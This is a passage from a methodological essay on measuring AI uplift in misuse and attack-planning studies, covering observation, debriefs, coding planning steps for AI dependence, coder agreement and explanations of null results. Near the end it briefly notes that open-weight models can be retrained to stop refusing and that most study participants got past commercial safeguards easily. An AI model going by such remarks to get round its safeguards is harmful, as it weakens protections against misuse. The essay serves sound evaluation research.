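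They recommend clear rules on when observers may step in. A planning exercise could also log the time and exact wording of each intervention, and report how far every team got before the first intervention. They also suggest dividing a task into independent segments, which would make help less necessary. A participant who fails one segment can begin the next from a prepared starting point, so researchers can observe every segment without intervening.

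The pilot's most useful observations were about how people and the AI system worked together. The researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which described red buttons that did not exist and distracted the volunteers. Some disliked its voice or its frequent questions, and people generally fell back on written instructions. Participants who used o1 reported that its answers were often too detailed and that sifting through them slowed the work.

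That last finding is a self-report about speed, and the article gives no timings to check it against. The ChatGPT group completed the procedure more often on the first attempt, so overlong answers may have slowed participants without preventing success, or participants may have overestimated the delay. Recording how long they spent reading each answer could help to tell which.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue for observation as a "co-equal outcome" partly because it can show where a safeguard might interrupt uplift. The confusion over equipment, for example, led them to suggest that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory devices. They also propose running a few large observational studies to find where AI helps, then turning the findings into tests that researchers can repeat cheaply on new models. Observation is well suited to supplying such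 hypotheses, but researchers would also have to count to judge how much a problem matters. The article describes the red-button error as frequent without reporting how often it happened or how much work was lost to it.

### Debriefs

A debrief can reveal things that no one typed or said during the work, such as a private doubt or a reason for ignoring an answer. People can often report what they did and noticed, but they are less able to report what caused their decisions. A member may remember reading a suggestion from the AI system, but whether it changed the plan depends on what the team would have done without it, which the member never saw.

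Self-reports can also conflict with each other and with logs. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 regular chatbot users for two weeks. In the second week, a browser tool showed them warnings about questionable answers. Afterwards, 32 of the 45 associated the tool with asking more follow-up questions, but participants' average rating of how often they asked such questions fell slightly from the first week to the second. Two to three weeks later, 26 said they now checked answers more when using chatbots without the tool than they had before the study.

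The logs showed only a small change. Users requested sources, checked facts or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged answers in the first week, when they could not see the tool's warnings, and after 10.8% in the second. The difference between participants' rates in the two weeks was not statistically significant (p = 0.321). This does not prove that the 32 people were mistaken, because the logs covered only the next message to the chatbot and missed any checking on other websites. A follow-up question also does not have to challenge the answer, and the language model that classified the messages agreed only moderately with human coders. The episode shows that the answer to "did you change how you worked?" depends heavily on how and when an interviewer asks.

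Participants' confidence is a useful but imperfect guide to whether their answers are right. In the study by Mei and colleagues, participants were right 10.2% of the time at the lowest confidence rating and 92.0% of the time at the highest. Even so, they gave 102 wrong answers with high confidence, a third of all their errors, and 36 of the 62 participants did so at least once. People can also misjudge how useful AI is overall. RAND's most satisfied teams did not write the best plans, and software developers have misjudged whether AI was speeding them up.

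Social pressure may also shape what participants tell an interviewer. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) combined diaries with interviews in people's homes and offices, and found that unspoken norms affect how people discuss their use of AI. A planner may play down the AI's role to appear competent, or exaggerate it because the researchers are obviously interested in AI.

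Interviewing team members separately therefore makes sense. In a group, the first or most senior speaker can shape the shared account, and others may adjust their memories to fit. Separate interviews preserve disagreements, which often point to the moments that most need checking. Once the researchers have recorded each member's account, they can bring the team together to discuss those moments.

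Interviews should take place soon after the work they cover. Over several weeks, team members forget options they rejected, and a decision that was uncertain at the time may come to seem obvious. Interviews should always take place before anyone learns the team's score, because people who know that a plan did badly will look for something to blame. In a long exercise, short weekly debriefs are better than one interview at the end, although repeated questions about AI may encourage teams to use it more.

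Researchers can rely less on participants' memory by asking them to think aloud as they work. In an evaluation of a research tool, *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) had participants do this for about 40 minutes while an interviewer asked neutral questions and another person took notes. However, people who must keep explaining their choices may begin to choose differently. Team members already voice some of their thinking when they try to persuade one another, so an audio recording can capture part of it without an interviewer asking questions.

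Debriefs can use the critical decision method, an interview technique from psychologists who study expert judgement. The interviewer selects one difficult decision, asks for an account of it, works out the sequence of events with the participant, and then goes back over it with more detailed questions. These might cover what the participant knew at each point, which other options were open, and what would have changed their mind. The answers are easier to compare with a log than a general opinion about whether AI was helpful would be. "What did you do after this answer?" is a more neutral question than "How did this answer help?", which presupposes that the answer helped.

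The interviewer should have the log at hand but ask for the participant's own account first, because someone who sees the log at the start may build a story around it. After that account is recorded, showing the participant the relevant exchange can prompt further memories and expose contradictions. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of AI companions, participants in a diary exercise similarly went back through their chat histories and added screenshots to their answers. They could choose which passages to share, which was appropriate for intimate conversations. In a misuse study, the researchers should select the passages, because participants may leave out exchanges that embarrass them.

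### One decision in three records

In an invented example, a three-person team has too little time to work out all four stages of its plan. On Tuesday it drops the fourth stage. The team consists of an operator, who types all the prompts, an organiser with experience of managing projects, and an editor who looks after the draft. The researchers have these records:

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Usage log | At 10:14 on Tuesday, the operator asks how to shorten the schedule. The AI system gives three options, one of which is to drop stage four. |
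| Observer's notes | At 11:30 on Tuesday, the organiser proposes dropping stage four and refers to an earlier project. The others agree. Nobody mentions AI. |
| Debrief with the operator | The idea came from the AI system. |
| Debrief with the organiser | The idea was her own. |
| Debrief with the editor | The team had already settled the matter on Monday. |

Taken alone, the log suggests that the team adopted the AI system's advice within hours. The observer's notes suggest that the team relied on a member's experience. More of the records support the second view, but tallying them would count some of the evidence twice, because the observer and the organiser are both describing what the organiser said at 11:30.

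It is better to start with what each source could have known. The observer was scheduled to be with another team until 11:00, so her notes can't show whether anyone discussed the AI system's answer before then. Researchers can check the editor's claim against the saved drafts. Monday's last version still contains stage four, so the team had probably not made its decision yet. But it also contains a comment, added at 17:20, in which the organiser asks whether the stage is necessary. This would explain why the editor remembers the matter as settled, and it shows that the organiser had doubts about the stage before the AI system produced any output about it.

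The researchers still need to know whether the AI system's suggestion reached her. They interview the operator and the organiser again, separately, and this time show them the log. The operator remembers reading the three options aloud soon after they appeared. The organiser remembers hearing a list but not what was on it. These recollections are weaker evidence than the dated comment, because the log may have prompted them, but they make it likely that the operator read the suggestion aloud in her presence before she made her proposal.

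The accounts now fit together fairly well. The organiser questioned stage four on Monday, the AI system offered its removal as an option on Tuesday morning, and she proposed removing it later that morning. The operator was right that the AI system had suggested the change, and the organiser was right that she had thought of it herself. The researchers can conclude that the AI system did not start her doubts, but they can't tell whether hearing the option led her to propose the change, and should record that as unresolved. If the operator had been working in another building until 11:30 and had told nobody about the answer, the researchers would have had reason to read the same log and plan as a coincidence.

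## Coding which planning steps drew on AI

Reconstructing one decision from logs, notes and interviews can take hours, and a dozen teams working for weeks will make hundreds of decisions. To compare teams, researchers have to give every planning step a small set of codes. A code is a label, such as "asked the AI system about this step but rejected its answer", with a written rule for when it applies. A codebook collects the rules and examples so that two people who read the same records should assign the same labels.

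### Dividing the work into steps

Suppose several teams are each planning a three-day trade fair, and some of them use an AI system. Their steps might include choosing the dates, booking a hall, dividing the budget and deciding when exhibitors arrive. A step begins when someone first raises the issue and ends when the team settles it for the last time.

The share of steps coded as using AI depends on how finely researchers divide the plan. Suppose the AI system supplied all five figures in a team's budget, and the team made five other decisions without it. If the budget counts as one step, the team used AI for one step in six (17%). If each figure counts as a step, the team used AI for five steps in ten (50%). Researchers therefore need to decide what counts as a step before they look at how teams used AI.

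Researchers also shouldn't let the chat log define the steps. If every new topic in the chat starts a step, decisions that team members made by talking among themselves are left out, and AI seems to have played a part in nearly everything. It is safer for task experts who haven't seen the logs to list the decisions that any plan must settle. Coders can add decisions that only some teams faced and report them separately. The same experts can rate the importance of each step in advance, which helps show whether teams used AI mainly for minor matters.

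In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026) similarly divided the logs of 36 graduate students who did data-analysis homework with a built-in AI assistant. Each "episode" in the logs had a single goal, such as removing duplicate entries, and was roughly the size of a planning step. They then split each episode into four stages: forming an intention, expressing it as code or a prompt, understanding the output, and judging whether it was good enough. Similar stages would be useful in a planning exercise because they would distinguish a team that asks an AI system what to do next from one that asks it to check finished work.

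Of the 1,483 stages that Ma and colleagues coded, 62% received a code for AI use. But these codes include missed opportunities, where a student could have benefited from AI but didn't use it, so students used AI in fewer than 62% of the stages. To code a missed opportunity, someone has to guess what the AI system would have contributed, so a misuse study should leave missed opportunities out of its usage figures.

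### Linking steps to logs and drafts

The analyst next finds the records that belong to each step. To trace facts in their participants' public notices, Mei and colleagues followed passages in the final draft back through the saved versions to their earliest appearance, then searched the chat for the same information. Their software counted text as a match if it was identical or if a copy and paste had been recorded. A language model judged the remaining candidates, in which the wording differed. Sessions averaged 34 draft versions and 17 chat messages for about 20 minutes of writing, so an exercise lasting several weeks would also need software to find likely matches and people to check the doubtful ones.

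Working backwards misses anything the team left out of the final draft. If a team considered an outdoor venue and abandoned it, the final draft has no passage to start from. The analyst must therefore also work forwards from the AI system's suggestions and from deleted passages. This produces a timeline for each step, with the first mention of the question, the exchanges with the AI system, other sources consulted, changes to the draft, and any relevant notes or interview answers.

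A match between the AI system's output and the plan shows only that both contain the same idea. To code uptake, the analyst also needs evidence that the idea passed from the output to the plan. For example, the person who read the answer may have pasted it into the draft or proposed the idea at the next meeting.

### A scale of dependence

Coders can then record how much each decision depended on the AI system:

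| Code | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not consulted | The team did not ask the AI system about the step. | Members choose the dates from their own calendars. |
| Consulted and rejected | The team considered an answer and decided against it. | The AI system suggests opening on Friday, but the team opens on Saturday. |
| Used to confirm | The team had already decided, asked, and kept its decision. | The team has chosen a hall and asks whether it is suitable. |
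| Used to speed up | The AI system did work that the team had already specified. | The AI system turns the team's figures into a budget table. |
| Source, also found elsewhere | The AI system supplied content that another source also gave the team. | The AI system and a trade association's website give the same rule for spacing stands. |
| Source, found nowhere else | The AI system supplied content that appears in no other source in the team's records. | The AI system proposes an arrival schedule, and the team adopts it. |

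If a team used AI in several ways for one step, the coder assigns the code furthest down the table. Coders also need a "can't tell" option for missing or contradictory records, because a gap in the log is not evidence that the team didn't consult the AI system.

The right code often depends on the order of events. "Used to confirm" requires evidence that the team had its answer before consulting the AI, such as a dated draft. The wording of the team's question may also provide this evidence. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied people who were not security professionals as they used language models to help identify fraudulent emails and network intrusions. The researchers coded whether each question already contained the participant's own verdict. A planning study could use the same code to identify requests for confirmation.

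The last code in the table, "nowhere else in the team's records", does not show that the content was available only from the AI system. A team that trusts the system may stop searching, so even a fact available from any search engine would receive this code. The same fact would receive the code above it if the team had checked other sources. Researchers can look at whether control teams also found the content. If several did, the AI system was not the only way to get it.

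Some cases are hard to place on the scale. Suppose the AI system suggests admitting exhibitors in three waves, and two hours later a team member proposes "letting people in by zone". Coders should compare the decisions, not the wording, but staggered arrival is a common solution, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence. If the member also proposes the same three time slots and had the AI system's answer open on her screen, the system was probably a source. If only the general idea matches and nobody remembers where it came from, coders should choose "can't tell".

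A wrong answer can also lead to a good idea. Suppose the AI system gives the hall's capacity as 900. A member doubts this and checks the floor plan, which gives 600. She also notices a second entrance on the plan, and the team redesigns the layout around it. The code for the capacity is "consulted and rejected". The layout is harder to code because its content came from the floor plan, but the member might not have looked at the plan without the wrong answer. A separate yes-or-no mark for "prompted by AI" would record this connection without crediting the AI system with content it didn't supply.

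If the AI system advises cancelling the opening dinner and the team does so, the finished plan contains no dinner, and a coder who looks only at the plan will miss the step. The codebook should treat a decision to leave something out like any other decision. If nobody had questioned the dinner before and no other source suggested cancelling it, the AI system was the only recorded source. If a member had already questioned the dinner, "source, also found elsewhere" fits better than "used to confirm", because the team had not yet decided to cancel it.

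### Purpose and quality

Two teams with the same dependence codes may have wanted different things from the AI system. Ma and colleagues distinguished requests to improve a plan, write code, explain something and evaluate results. They found that students with more technical experience used AI more to improve their plans, while novices relied on it more to get past immediate problems such as error messages. For most planning exercises, "write code" could be changed to "draft or calculate".

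An answer's quality and the confidence of its wording each need their own code. In the email task, Tariq and colleagues judged 79% of the model's answers accurate, 12% inconclusive and 9% wrong. About half were worded definitively. Participants' odds of following the advice were almost five times as high when the wording was definitive (p = 0.026). Researchers who coded only accuracy might conclude that people followed an answer because it was good, when those people were responding to its confident wording.

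Coding for quality also lets researchers separate helpful uptake from harmful uptake. Across the two tasks, Tariq and colleagues counted 28 cases where participants corrected a wrong answer after correct advice, and 8 where they abandoned a right answer after wrong advice. In another 14 cases, participants ignored correct advice and kept a wrong answer. Counting uptake alone would give 36 changed answers, but the net gain was only 20 correct answers.

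Tariq and colleagues could make these counts because every item had a known answer. Many planning steps don't, so specialists have to rate the AI system's output, preferably without knowing whether the team used that output. They should check it against reliable references, because good writing can hide a mistake. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave management consultants a business case designed to be difficult for AI, with one correct recommendation. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. But judges who didn't know the correct answer rated recommendations made with AI as more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong.

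### Working patterns

The terms "centaur" and "cyborg", which RAND's researchers applied to their teams, come from the working-paper version of the same research, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023). A later analysis added a third pattern, the "self-automator". Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI* summarises the analysis, and Fortune (2026) reports that it covered 244 consultants and nearly 5,000 exchanges with GPT-4, or about 20 per person. The patterns differ in ways that coders can look for in a log:

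| Pattern | Share of consultants | Signs in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 14% | Requests for general information or methods, and for improvements to text the person has written |
| Cyborg | 60% | Repeated exchanges in which the person breaks up the task, checks output, adds data and objects to answers |
| Self-automator | 27% | All the material in one or two prompts, followed by few or no edits |

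Of the self-automators, 44% used the AI's output without changing it. Centaurs made the most accurate recommendations, according to MIT Sloan, and were about as persuasive as cyborgs. This doesn't show that working as a centaur improves accuracy, because the consultants chose how to work, and the more able ones may have preferred to do the analysis themselves.

In a team exercise, coders should assign a pattern to each member for each step, because one member may work as a cyborg on the schedule while another never opens the chat. A single label for the whole team would also hide changes over time, such as when several of RAND's teams returned to divided tasks. Coders should record refusals because they may explain such a change.

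The pattern of use is also a poor indicator of dependence on AI. A self-automator may delegate a step and get back only what any website would have provided, and a cyborg may reject every suggestion after thirty exchanges.

### Why control teams need the same coding

If AI was a source of content for 40% of the AI arm's steps, it is tempting to call that the AI system's contribution. But teams without AI also get content from somewhere. Here is an invented comparison of the main source for each step:

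| Main source | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Members' own knowledge | 35% | 40% |
| Websites and documents | 25% | 60% |
| AI system | 40% | 0% |

The AI arm took much less of its content from websites and documents than the control arm did, and almost as much from its members' own knowledge. This suggests that the AI system mostly replaced searching. Without the control arm's figures, the 40% could equally mean that AI had filled gaps that other teams left empty.

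This comparison is fair only if the records are equally detailed in both arms. A chat log preserves the full text of every answer, while a browser history may contain only page addresses. Coders could then trace content to a source more easily in the AI arm. Saving a copy of each page that a team opens would reduce this imbalance. The dependence scale would then also work for websites, with "website" in place of "AI system".

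Coders should also look for AI use outside the log. Ma and colleagues banned tools such as ChatGPT but noticed that some students used them anyway. These students tended either to get reasonable grades while leaving few records or to paste in large blocks of code with no apparent origin. The researchers excluded students who reported or visibly used other tools from their log analysis. This is sensible when describing how people use a particular assistant, but in a randomised experiment it could make the arms less comparable, so it would be better to keep such teams and mark the doubtful steps.

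### Checking whether coders agree

Two people should code the same steps independently, without knowing how experts scored the plans. They can code all the steps, or a random sample if there are too many. In the study by Tariq and colleagues, a second researcher coded 36% of the interactions and agreed with the first on 90%. Most disagreements were about what kind of analysis a participant wanted or how definite an answer was, and the researchers resolved them by discussion.

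A percentage like this can be misleading, because two coders will agree on some steps by luck. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 steps drew on AI:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 30 | 12 |
| Coder A: no | 8 | 50 |

They agree on 80 steps, so observed agreement is 0.80. Coder A answers yes for 42% of steps and coder B for 38%. If their answers were unrelated, both would answer yes for 0.42 × 0.38 ≈ 16% of steps and no for 0.58 × 0.62 ≈ 36%, so they would agree on about 52% by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

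kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". The two teaching assistants who graded homework for Ma and colleagues reached 0.71.

These labels don't show whether agreement is good enough for a particular purpose. A kappa of 0.58 is adequate for saying that teams used AI for roughly 40% of their steps, since the coders' totals are 42 and 38. It is too low to rely on one coder's verdict about a single step, because both coders answered yes for only 30 of the 50 steps where at least one did.

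Unreliable codes also make real relationships look weaker. If coders' errors are independent of each other and unrelated to how well teams did, the correlation between one coder's answers and the ratings of the steps will shrink to about √0.58, or 76%, of its true size. A true correlation of 0.40 would appear as about 0.30. In a small study, that drop could hide a relationship that would otherwise be detected.

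When a code is rare, coders can agree on most steps and still have a low kappa. Suppose two coders agree that 2 steps out of 100 had AI as their only recorded source and that 90 did not, but each applies the code to 4 more steps that the other doesn't. They agree on 92% of the steps, but kappa is only 0.29 because they would agree on about 89% by chance. Rare cases may be the most important ones in a misuse study, so researchers should report kappa and the underlying counts for each code, not just one average for the whole codebook.

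Researchers should calculate kappa separately for each arm, using the codes assigned before any discussion. The coders can then compare their evidence, with a third person deciding the cases they can't settle. If a disagreement reveals an unclear rule, they should revise the codebook and recode the earlier steps that the rule covers.

### Coding with language models

Coding a single log by hand took Ma and colleagues more than two hours on average, even with a screen recording and a researcher who already knew the session. They therefore wrote the codebook by hand from ten logs and recordings, then had Claude Sonnet 4 apply it to 7,315 logged events. One researcher checked 10% of the results and found 75% of the labels correct. Accuracy was lower for AI use (70.9%) than for whether a stage had succeeded (81.3%).

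Errors of this size will probably affect the two arms unequally, which makes them more likely to distort a comparison. The AI arm's logs contain long, clearly worded answers that a model can easily match to a plan, while the control arm's sources may be scattered across dozens of websites. A model may also refuse to code some passages about dangerous subjects, and those passages may be more common in one arm.

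In an invented example, each arm has 1,000 steps, and the code records whether an outside source, such as a website or the AI system, supplied the content. A language model codes every step. People then code a random sample of 100 steps from each arm without seeing the model's labels:

| | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model's "yes" codes, all 1,000 steps | 60% | 45% |
| Model's "yes" codes, sample | 61% | 44% |
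| People's "yes" codes, sample | 51% | 50% |
| Correction, in percentage points | −10 | +6 |
| Corrected share | 50% | 51% |

The model's codes alone suggest that the AI arm relied on outside sources much more often than the control arm, with a gap of 15 percentage points. After the correction, the gap is −1 point. An overall accuracy figure might not have revealed the problem. If the model wrongly coded 14 steps as yes and 4 as no in the AI arm's sample, and 5 as yes and 11 as no in the control arm's, its accuracy was similar in the two arms (82% and 84%), but its errors raised the AI arm's rate and lowered the control arm's.

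The calculation for each arm is

corrected share = model's share of all steps + (people's share of the sample − model's share of the sample)

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It gives a valid estimate even if the model is inaccurate, but an inaccurate model adds little precision. In the example, the corrected gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, compared with 13 for the 200 hand-coded steps alone. These margins apply only to the steps in the study, and a claim about teams in general would also have to allow for differences between teams. The method also assumes that the people's codes are correct, so it can't make up for a codebook that people find hard to apply.

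In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues, 2025), 25 software-engineering researchers discussed using language models to code interviews and similar material. They expected to save time but worried about bias, lost context and results that would be hard to reproduce as models changed. Ornelas and colleagues gave them a procedure to discuss in which people review the model's output after every stage. The model also supplies a quotation and a justification for each code, so that a reviewer can quickly see what the code is based on.

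In comparisons between arms, the same version of the model should code both, because an update partway through could create a difference between them. It may also be wise to use a model from a different company than the model under study, as Elangovan and colleagues' tool did by default when checking chatbot answers. This avoids having a model assess its own output, though the two models may still make the same mistakes.

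### What researchers can publish

Transcripts from misuse studies may contain dangerous information, so researchers often can't release them. Outsiders then can't check whether a coder identified the right source, overlooked an earlier draft or mistook a joke for agreement. High agreement between the study's own coders doesn't solve this, because people trained by the same researcher may make the same mistakes.

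Researchers can still publish the codebook, with harmless examples in place of the real ones, and the prompts they gave to any language model. They can also release a table with one row for each planning step, giving the study arm, an anonymous team number, the step's place in the sequence and both coders' original codes. With this table, outsiders could recalculate the shares and the kappas, test whether the results depend on a few teams, and check how the results change if they merge two codes that the coders often confused.

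Even without transcripts, a table whose rows name the planning steps could show readers which parts of an attack AI helps with most. Broad labels such as "technical" and "logistical" reduce this risk but make the data less useful. With only a few three-person teams, colleagues might also recognise individuals from detailed timings, so researchers may need to report the order of events without exact times.

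Someone from outside the study has to see some of the records to check the coding itself. An independent reviewer with permission to read them could draw a random sample of steps from each arm, code them without seeing the original codes, and publish the level of agreement. The reviewer should choose the sample, because the researchers might unintentionally favour clear cases. Researchers could also run a short exercise on a harmless task, such as the trade fair, and release all of its records. Anyone could then test the codebook's rules on those records, although coders who agree well on a trade fair may agree less on a more technical plan.

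## Explanations of a null or small effect and the records that separate them

Once researchers have coded which planning steps drew on AI, they can ask why access to it made little difference to the scores. For access to raise a team's score, the team must use the AI system, get a correct answer, believe it and put it into the plan. The answer must be better or quicker than what the team would have found online, and it must improve a step that the result depends on. The judges' ratings must reflect the improvement, and control teams must lack similar help. A null result can occur because any of these conditions fails, or by chance.

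### The rival explanations

"AI wasn't much help" would fit almost any log. Researchers need explanations that are specific enough for the records to contradict:

- Little use: teams consulted the AI system on few planning steps, although it would have answered.
- Refusal: teams asked for help, but the system declined or left out the part they needed.
- Wrong answers: the system gave incorrect answers, and teams built them into their plans.
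- Poor elicitation: the system could have given a useful answer, but nobody asked in a way that produced it.
- Disbelief: the system gave a useful answer, but the team discarded it.
- No advantage over the internet: teams adopted useful answers but could have found equivalent content online about as quickly.
- Checking costs: the system saved time, but teams spent about as much extra time verifying its answers.
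- Help with the wrong steps: the system improved some steps, but a different step determined whether the plan could work.
- AI in the control arm: control teams also got help from AI.
- Insensitive score: AI teams wrote better plans, but the judges' ratings did not register the difference.
- Chance: AI improves such plans on average, but luck hid this, for instance because the strongest teams happened to be in the control arm.

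AI may have helped without the comparison showing it if control teams also used AI, the score was too insensitive, or random variation masked the effect. Under the other explanations, access to AI did little to improve the plans overall, at least with this model, these users and this amount of time.

The table shows what researchers would expect to find if each explanation were the main cause:

| Explanation | Record it predicts | Record that would count against it | Most easily mistaken for |
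|---|---|---|---|
| Little use | Few prompts from the first week onward | Regular use on important steps | Refusal |
| Refusal | Declined requests, then web searches on the same question | Full answers to most requests | Little use |
| Wrong answers | Errors in the AI's output that reappear in low-rated steps | Teams caught the errors, or the low-rated steps did not draw on AI | Chance |
| Poor elicitation | A skilled user gets a much better answer from the same model | A skilled user does no better | No advantage over the internet |
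| Disbelief | Correct answers in the log that teams rejected | Teams adopted most correct answers | Checking costs |
| No advantage over the internet | Control teams found the same content in similar time | AI teams used content that control teams missed or found much later | AI in the control arm |
| Checking costs | Less time spent finding content, and more spent verifying it, than in the control arm | Little verification, or many unused hours | Disbelief |
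| Help with the wrong steps | Higher ratings on some steps, but equally low ratings on the weakest step | Higher ratings on the weakest step, or on none | Insensitive score |
| AI in the control arm | AI pages, search summaries or unexplained pasted text in control records | Complete control records without any AI use | No advantage over the internet |
| Insensitive score | Experts prefer the AI teams' plans when they compare plans directly | Ratings rise when someone repairs a known fault in a plan | Help with the wrong steps |
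| Chance | A wide confidence interval, and arms that differed in skill beforehand | A narrow interval around zero, or the same result in a repeat study | Wrong answers, if the AI arm scored lower |

Researchers in other fields have compiled similar lists. EGAP's *10 Things Your Null Result Might Mean*, a guide to field experiments on public policy, covers faults in a programme's design, in its delivery and in the study itself. It adds that a precise null result without these faults is evidence worth publishing. Kane's *More than meets the ITT* (2024) describes seven explanations for null results in survey experiments and ways to check each one. ITT stands for "intention to treat", which means comparing people by the group researchers assigned them to.

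### Telling similar explanations apart

By the last week of an exercise, a team that never made much use of the AI system and a team that gave up after repeated refusals may both be sending one or two prompts a day. Coders can tell them apart from the early logs, because the second team's refusals come before its decline in use. Partial refusals are harder to spot, since a system can give a general answer without indicating that it has left anything out. To find them, coders can compare vague replies with the same model's replies to harmless questions of similar difficulty.

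A log alone can't show that elicitation was poor, because it contains only the answers that teams received. Researchers can test this explanation by having a skilled user put the team's problem to the same version of the model, using only information the team had at the time. Specialists then rate both answers without knowing who obtained which. If the skilled user's answer is much better, the model could have helped more than it did, although a novice might never have got that answer.

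An easier check is to give the whole task to the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models working alone often outscored novices using them, and concluded that the novices weren't getting the best available help. The gap in scores doesn't show whether the novices asked badly or rejected good answers, so researchers have to read the logs to find out.

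Disbelief and checking costs can also look alike, because in both cases a team gets an answer and then searches the web. A team that disbelieves the answer drops it, while a team that checks it may adopt it hours later. Researchers also need time records from both arms, as these invented figures for one planning step show:

| | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and drafting content | 10 hours | 14 hours |
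| Checking it | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| Total | 17 hours | 17 hours |

The AI system saved four hours of drafting but added four hours of checking. Without the control arm's figures, a reader would attribute all seven hours of checking to the AI system.

Control participants may benefit from earlier AI use that the study's records don't show. Kane warns about participants who encountered something similar to the treatment before the experiment began. For example, a control team member who has worked with chatbots for a year may have learned from them how to break down a project, and can use that skill in the study. Researchers can ask about past AI use before they assign teams, then check whether the effect is larger among people with little experience. The problem grows as AI spreads. Kane cites the political scientist Slothuus's warning that experimenters may find no effect precisely when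 the effect outside the experiment is strongest.

If most plans are rated near one end of the scale, the ratings may not show a gain. EGAP gives the example of schools that define "on time" so generously that nearly every pupil qualifies, so a programme can barely improve measured punctuality. In a planning exercise, researchers could test the scale by having a specialist repair one known fault in a finished plan, then giving the original and repaired versions to different judges. If several such repairs ought to matter but don't raise the rating, a null result on that scale is weak evidence that the teams' plans were equally good.

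Helpful and harmful effects can also cancel out. Suppose AI raises half the teams' scores by one point, because their members recognise errors, and lowers the other half's by one point. The average stays the same, but the scores spread out. Kane suggests comparing the spread in the two arms. If the standard deviation is 1.2 points without AI, it would be about 1.56 with AI (√(1.2² + 1²)), which makes the variance 1.7 times as large. But with six teams in each arm, one variance would have to be about seven times the other for the difference to be statistically significant. Researchers can't detect this pattern from scores alone in such a small exercise, so they would have to look in the logs for teams that AI clearly helped or misled.

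### When AI helps with a step that is not the obstacle

A large improvement in one part of a plan can almost disappear from the overall result. Take a plan with two steps, both of which must succeed. The first has a 0.7 chance of success and the second only 0.05. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole plan succeeds is the product of the two. AI raises the first step's chance to 0.9 and leaves the second unchanged:

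- without AI: 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, or 3.5%
- with AI: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, or 4.5%

AI has cut the first step's failure rate from 30% to 10%, but overall success has risen only from 3.5% to 4.5%. Even a perfect first step would raise overall success only to 5%. If AI had instead raised the second step's success rate by the same 20 points, from 5% to 25%, overall success would have reached 17.5%.

If researchers could observe success and failure directly, they would need about 60 teams in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in the first step, and about 6,000 in each arm for the same chance of detecting the improvement in overall success. A study of realistic size would therefore almost certainly miss the overall improvement, even if it clearly recorded the improvement in the first step.

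EGAP's guide describes a similar problem in an imagined counselling programme meant to raise school attendance. The pupils who need counselling most never meet a counsellor, partly because they don't trust adults at the school. The guide advises researchers to list every barrier and ask whether a programme that removes one can succeed while the others remain. Before a planning exercise starts, experts could name the steps most likely to defeat a plan, then rate those steps separately in both arms.

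Steps in real plans are rarely independent. A team that finishes the first step early can spend the extra time on the second. If this raised the second step's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.08, the overall chance would be 0.9 × 0.08 = 7.2%, about double the original figure. To find out whether AI helped indirectly with the hard step, researchers need to know how teams spent the time they saved.

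An increase of one percentage point could also matter. It raises the original chance of success by 29%, which would mean 45 successes in 1,000 attempts instead of 35. How much it matters depends on how many people try and how much damage each success would do.

### Failed delivery and failed theory

Health researchers have long had to explain why promising programmes had little effect. *Process evaluation of complex interventions* (Moore, Audrey and colleagues, 2015) presents the UK Medical Research Council's guidance on studying programmes with several interacting parts. It covers what staff delivered, how that produced change, and how the surroundings affected both. *A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions* (Skivington, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) updated the Council's wider guidance on such programmes.

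Moore and colleagues point out that a programme may have little effect because its design is weak or because staff didn't deliver it properly. If patients attend every session of an exercise course and get no fitter, the theory behind the course is probably flawed. If the organisers cancel half the sessions, the trial barely tests the theory.

To tell these cases apart, evaluators commonly measure fidelity (whether staff delivered the programme as intended), dose (how much of it they delivered) and reach (whether the intended people came into contact with it). In an attack-planning exercise, fidelity would include whether teams had the intended model, tools and settings. Dose would be the amount of AI assistance they received, and reach would be which members saw that assistance and which planning steps it was used in. If the operator doesn't share the AI's answers with the rest of the team,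 the dose may be high but the reach poor.

AI use in the control arm is a delivery problem because it makes the arms more alike than the researchers intended. If AI had no advantage over the internet, the theory that it would help was wrong for that model and task. Refusals could count as a delivery problem or a failure of the theory, depending on what the researchers want to know. Safeguards are part of a commercial product, so teams in a study of that product have received what is being tested even if it refuses half of their requests. If the researchers instead want to know what the underlying model could do for someone who gets past the safeguards, refusals mean that teams did not receive what was being tested.

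Moore and colleagues advise evaluators to help correct delivery problems in a pilot but ideally not in the main trial, because their help would make the programme less like what people would receive outside the study. Researchers could similarly coach teams with poor prompting skills during a pilot, but they should not coach them in the main exercise unless coaching is part of what they want to test.

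The guidance also recommends basic measurements from every site and detailed study of a few, which suits team exercises. Researchers can count prompts, refusals and hours for every team, then reconstruct the decisions of two or three. They should choose those teams before seeing the scores, or they may pick the ones that make the best story.

### Why the cause matters for risk

A null result caused by refusals doesn't carry over to a model without safeguards. Some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing. Safeguards on commercial products also vary in how much they obstruct people. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

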